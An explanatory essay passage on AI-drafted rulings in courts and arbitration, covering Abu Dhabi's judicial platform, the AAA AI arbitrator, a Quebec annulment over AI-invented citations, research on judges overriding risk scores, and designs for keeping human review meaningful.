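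### Machines that write the first draft

By contrast, Abu Dhabi's judicial department announced in July 2026 a platform that would cover all of the courts' work within 18 months, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). The first phase, which began operating in September, serves prosecutors and criminal courts. For certain types of case, it recommends decisions and drafts judgments that cite statutes and earlier rulings. The judge or prosecutor makes the final decision, and Al-Ittihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026) reports that the recommendations neither bind them nor affect their independence.

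A rule can make an AI recommendation non-binding, but the recommendation may still influence judges. A court can find out whether it does only by comparing what judges decide with and without it.

The best-documented drafting tool is the AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, the body that Bridget McCormack leads. In arbitration, a private decision-maker whom the parties have agreed to use settles their dispute, usually with a binding ruling called an award. American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

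1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check the AI's summary of what they submitted.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

Both parties must opt in to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. The association trained the tool on its own past construction awards, and at its launch in November 2025 it covered only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents (American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025)). These cases have no live witnesses, so nobody has to judge who is lying, the task that British judges in Solovey and colleagues' focus groups most wanted to keep.

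In early testing, the tool made cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper. As of March 2026 it had not yet produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so those savings have not yet been shown in real disputes.

The association insists that the decision stays human. But the parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator spent two days testing it or signed it after ten minutes. The association also expects the tool to increase the number of cases its arbitrators handle, which could leave less time for each. With little effort, it could reassure people by publishing how often its arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome.

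### Two courts on delegation

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because he had relied too heavily on AI. He had sided with a health authority in a dispute over care services, and the AI tool he used had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The judge told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days (Law360, *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*, 2026).

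The losing side had also argued that the award got the law wrong. The court rejected that argument, and Gowling WLG explains that a mistake of law is no ground for annulling an award in Quebec. It annulled the award because the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to the ruling, quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). The court did not forbid arbitrators from using AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may survive if the arbitrator used it only in a minor way.

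In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada faced a similar accusation but did not have to examine it. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied "wholly" on AI to rule in his case. American judges have absolute immunity from being sued over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. The man argued that a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act. The court dismissed the suit because issuing a ruling in a pending case is a normal judicial function. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that the judge used AI at all. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* stresses that the decision also does not settle whether judges may use AI this way.

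The two outcomes are compatible because the Quebec case was about whether an award should stand, while the Nevada case was about whether a judge could be sued. Immunity doesn't stop a losing party from appealing the ruling. But an appeal based on delegation needs evidence. Fake citations exposed the arbitrator in Montreal. A model that cites only real cases wouldn't leave that evidence, so this kind of delegation will become harder to detect as the tools improve.

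### What judges do with risk scores

Courts have little experience with AI drafts, but they have long used a simpler kind of machine advice. Many American courts give judges a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges are free to ignore the score. Several studies have examined what happened after judges began receiving these scores.

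From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every bail decision. The default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became release without payment, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose slightly.

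Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The judges' overrides therefore added a racial disparity to whatever faults the score itself had.

Virginia used risk scores in sentencing to help judges identify people who could safely stay out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences than before and those with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason is that judges continued to be lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend.

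Judged by risk alone, that leniency was a mistake. But judges also consider what an offender deserves, and they have long given young people lighter sentences because they think them less to blame. This is the best evidence that a human in the loop can preserve moral judgement. It also suggests that studies overstate how bad judges are when they count every departure from a forecast as an error. However, if judges will not use youth, one of the strongest predictors, a court gains much less from the prediction than the tool's designers promised.

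It is hard to judge whether overriding an algorithm was the right decision, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in their study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges seemed to make better use than the others of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events.

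Human oversight can work, but it depends heavily on who does it. A court that adds a judge to the loop without selecting for this skill will usually not get one who does it well. The finding is also about bail, where the main question is what the defendant will do if released, so it does not carry over to decisions about what someone deserves.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to judges. The court provided a score in some cases and withheld it in others. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the decisions. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that the score alone, or a language model of the time alone, would have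 done worse than the judge. The trial covered only one county, and newer models might do better.

Given these results, courts should not expect the fall in jailing that the New York bail study projected if judges can override the forecast.

### Trusting too much, and trusting selectively

A judge with automation bias accepts the machine's answer even when something in the file should have made her question it. That would look like the opposite of what happened in Kentucky. In selective adherence, people follow the machine when its answer matches what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. A judge who thinks young men from one neighbourhood are dangerous may cite a high score as proof and dismiss a low one as an error. She would overrule the machine often enough to look independent while using its scores to support her own prejudice.

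*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice that matches stereotypes. People were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice, so the experiments found no automation bias. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group it concerned, whoever gave it. A repeat with civil servants did not find this effect. The repeat took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against families who claimed childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more careful.

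Neither bias is inevitable, and both probably depend on the tool. A risk score is only a number, which a judge can easily disregard. A draft judgment comes with a summary of the evidence, citations and a conclusion that follows from them, and a judge who rejects it has to write another. Judges who resisted scores may find drafts much harder to reject, but nobody has yet run the equivalent of the Kentucky study on draft judgments.

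Under the AI Act, the judges who are prone to these problems may also be responsible for spotting them. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) examines what happens if courts meet the Act's oversight duty by assigning it to the judges who use the tool. Each judge would review the tool's outputs and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to them. After weighing judges' skills, motives, duties and biases, Banks concludes that the task is too big for them alone. One reason is that a judge who sees one case at a time cannot notice that a tool is slightly too harsh on a certain kind of defendant. That pattern shows up only across hundreds of cases, so someone else has to look for it.

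### How a reviewer can add errors

Even an unbiased reviewer can add more errors than she removes when the tool is already accurate. Suppose a tool prepares 1,000 rulings and gets 50 (5 per cent) wrong. A reviewer corrects 15 of those errors (30 per cent), leaving 35. But she also overrides 4 per cent of the 950 correct rulings, which adds 38 errors. The total rises to 73, an error rate of 7.3 per cent.

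The same reviewer would improve a bad tool and ruin an excellent one:

| Tool's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct rulings spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 32 | 172 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 38 | 73 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 47 |

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer fixes more errors than she introduces. This requires c × e to be greater than w × (1 − e), where e is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors she catches and w is the share of its correct rulings she wrongly overrides. At a 5 per cent error rate, c has to be more than 19 times w, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the correct rulings would have to catch over 76 per cent of the errors. At a 1 per cent error rate, the same reviewer would introduce more errors than she fixed even if she caught every one of the tool's.

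The numbers are invented, and the comparison counts all errors equally, which criminal law does not. Suppose the 15 errors she caught were convictions of innocent people and the 38 she introduced were acquittals of guilty ones. Under Blackstone's ratio, each wrongful conviction counts as ten wrongful acquittals, so she would have prevented errors with a weight of 150 and added errors with a weight of 38, and the review would be well worth it. A court could aim for this result by letting a reviewer overturn the machine's convictions but not its acquittals.

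### Hardest to check where it matters most

The calculation needs an answer key, and much legal work doesn't have one. Peter Henderson, a Princeton computer scientist with a law degree, raises this concern with his co-authors Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the AI has the information that the answer depends on. Tasks of judgement, such as preparing a legal argument or resolving a dispute, have no clear correct answer. They are also the tasks that would change the profession most if machines could do them, and the researchers argue that enthusiasm therefore exceeds the evidence most where the stakes are highest.

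OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam. An exam score can mislead if the questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. GPT-4 could solve most programming puzzles published before its training data ended in September 2021 but not later ones, which suggests it had memorised some. The bar exam also tests knowledge of legal subjects more than the skills lawyers use with clients, and lawyers don't answer exam questions for a living. The concern about memorising is weaker for current models, because memorising cannot explain how they solve new problems. The concern about what the exam tests still applies, because a higher score doesn't make the exam a better measure of a lawyer's work.

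The same problem affects the human in the loop. Nobody can tell that a reviewer catches 30 per cent of a tool's errors without knowing which rulings were errors. That is simple to establish for a missed filing deadline but not for a custody dispute, so a court could run a review system for years without finding out whether the reviewers help.

Peter Henderson and his co-authors argue that tests resembling real use should determine which uses of AI are legitimate, not that a person must always make consequential legal decisions. Better evidence could therefore justify handing more decisions to AI, whereas no amount of it would defeat Stephen Henderson's argument from role-reversibility.

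They make an exception for tools that look for errors in legal documents. *Will AI transform law?*, a summary of the paper that two of its authors published in AI as Normal Technology, explains this exception. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple model to check rulings on benefit claims. If an official rejects a claim without addressing a medical condition that the applicant raised, the model flags the omission. The task is narrow, the tool has all the documents it needs, and the ruling either addresses the condition or doesn't. A person decides and the machine checks, which reverses the usual roles. The official does the reasoning before the model checks the ruling, and ignoring a false alarm takes little time.

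### Designs that might preserve judgement

Courts that want AI to advise on decisions as well as proofread could have judges decide first. A bail judge would record a provisional decision, then see the risk score, and explain any change of mind. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested deciding first, along with other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, on decisions about food. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so judges who choose their own software may avoid them.

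Having judges decide before they see the machine's answer removes most of the time savings, and a judge may defend her first answer out of pride. But unlike other designs, it gives the court a record of how often the machine changed a judge's mind and in which direction.

Written reasons help if judges must give them whether or not they follow the default. Kentucky required them only from judges who departed from it, which made agreeing easier. The judge would also have to write the reasons herself, because a model can produce pages of them on request. A court could at least require her to answer the losing side's best argument in her own words, which she can't do without understanding it.

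Letting people appeal to a human uses the reviewer's time better than having her approve every ruling, because the people affected point out which rulings to check. In the same example of 1,000 rulings with 50 errors, imagine that 30 of the people wronged appeal, along with 50 who were rightly ruled against. The reviewer who made things worse before, by catching 30 per cent of errors and spoiling 4 per cent of correct rulings, now corrects 9 rulings and spoils 2, so errors fall from 50 to 43. She should also catch a larger share of errors, because she has 80 cases to read instead of 1,000. However, the other 20 people who were wronged don't appeal, and they are likely to include those with the least money and the least confidence in courts. Making appeals free and available in one click would help some of them to appeal.

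A court could test whether its judges are paying attention when they review AI drafts by planting known mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the judges catch. It would withdraw those drafts before they affected anyone. The test works only for mistakes that everyone would recognise, such as an invented precedent or a misread date, but a judge who misses those is unlikely to be catching subtler ones.

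The remaining option is to limit AI by type of case. The arbitration association began with construction disputes in which both parties agreed to the process. India's draft keeps AI out of decisions about bail and witness credibility, while Abu Dhabi began with criminal cases, where an unexamined AI draft could do the most harm. A sensible order would start with money disputes and questions with checkable answers, such as whether a claim arrived in time, and would leave punishment until last, if AI were used for it at all.

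Keeping some cases free of AI may also protect the skill that oversight depends on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Polish clinics introduced an AI that highlights growths in the bowel, their doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. But a judge who has spent ten years approving AI drafts may similarly find it harder to tell when one is wrong, and a judge appointed after the drafts were introduced may never have learned how.
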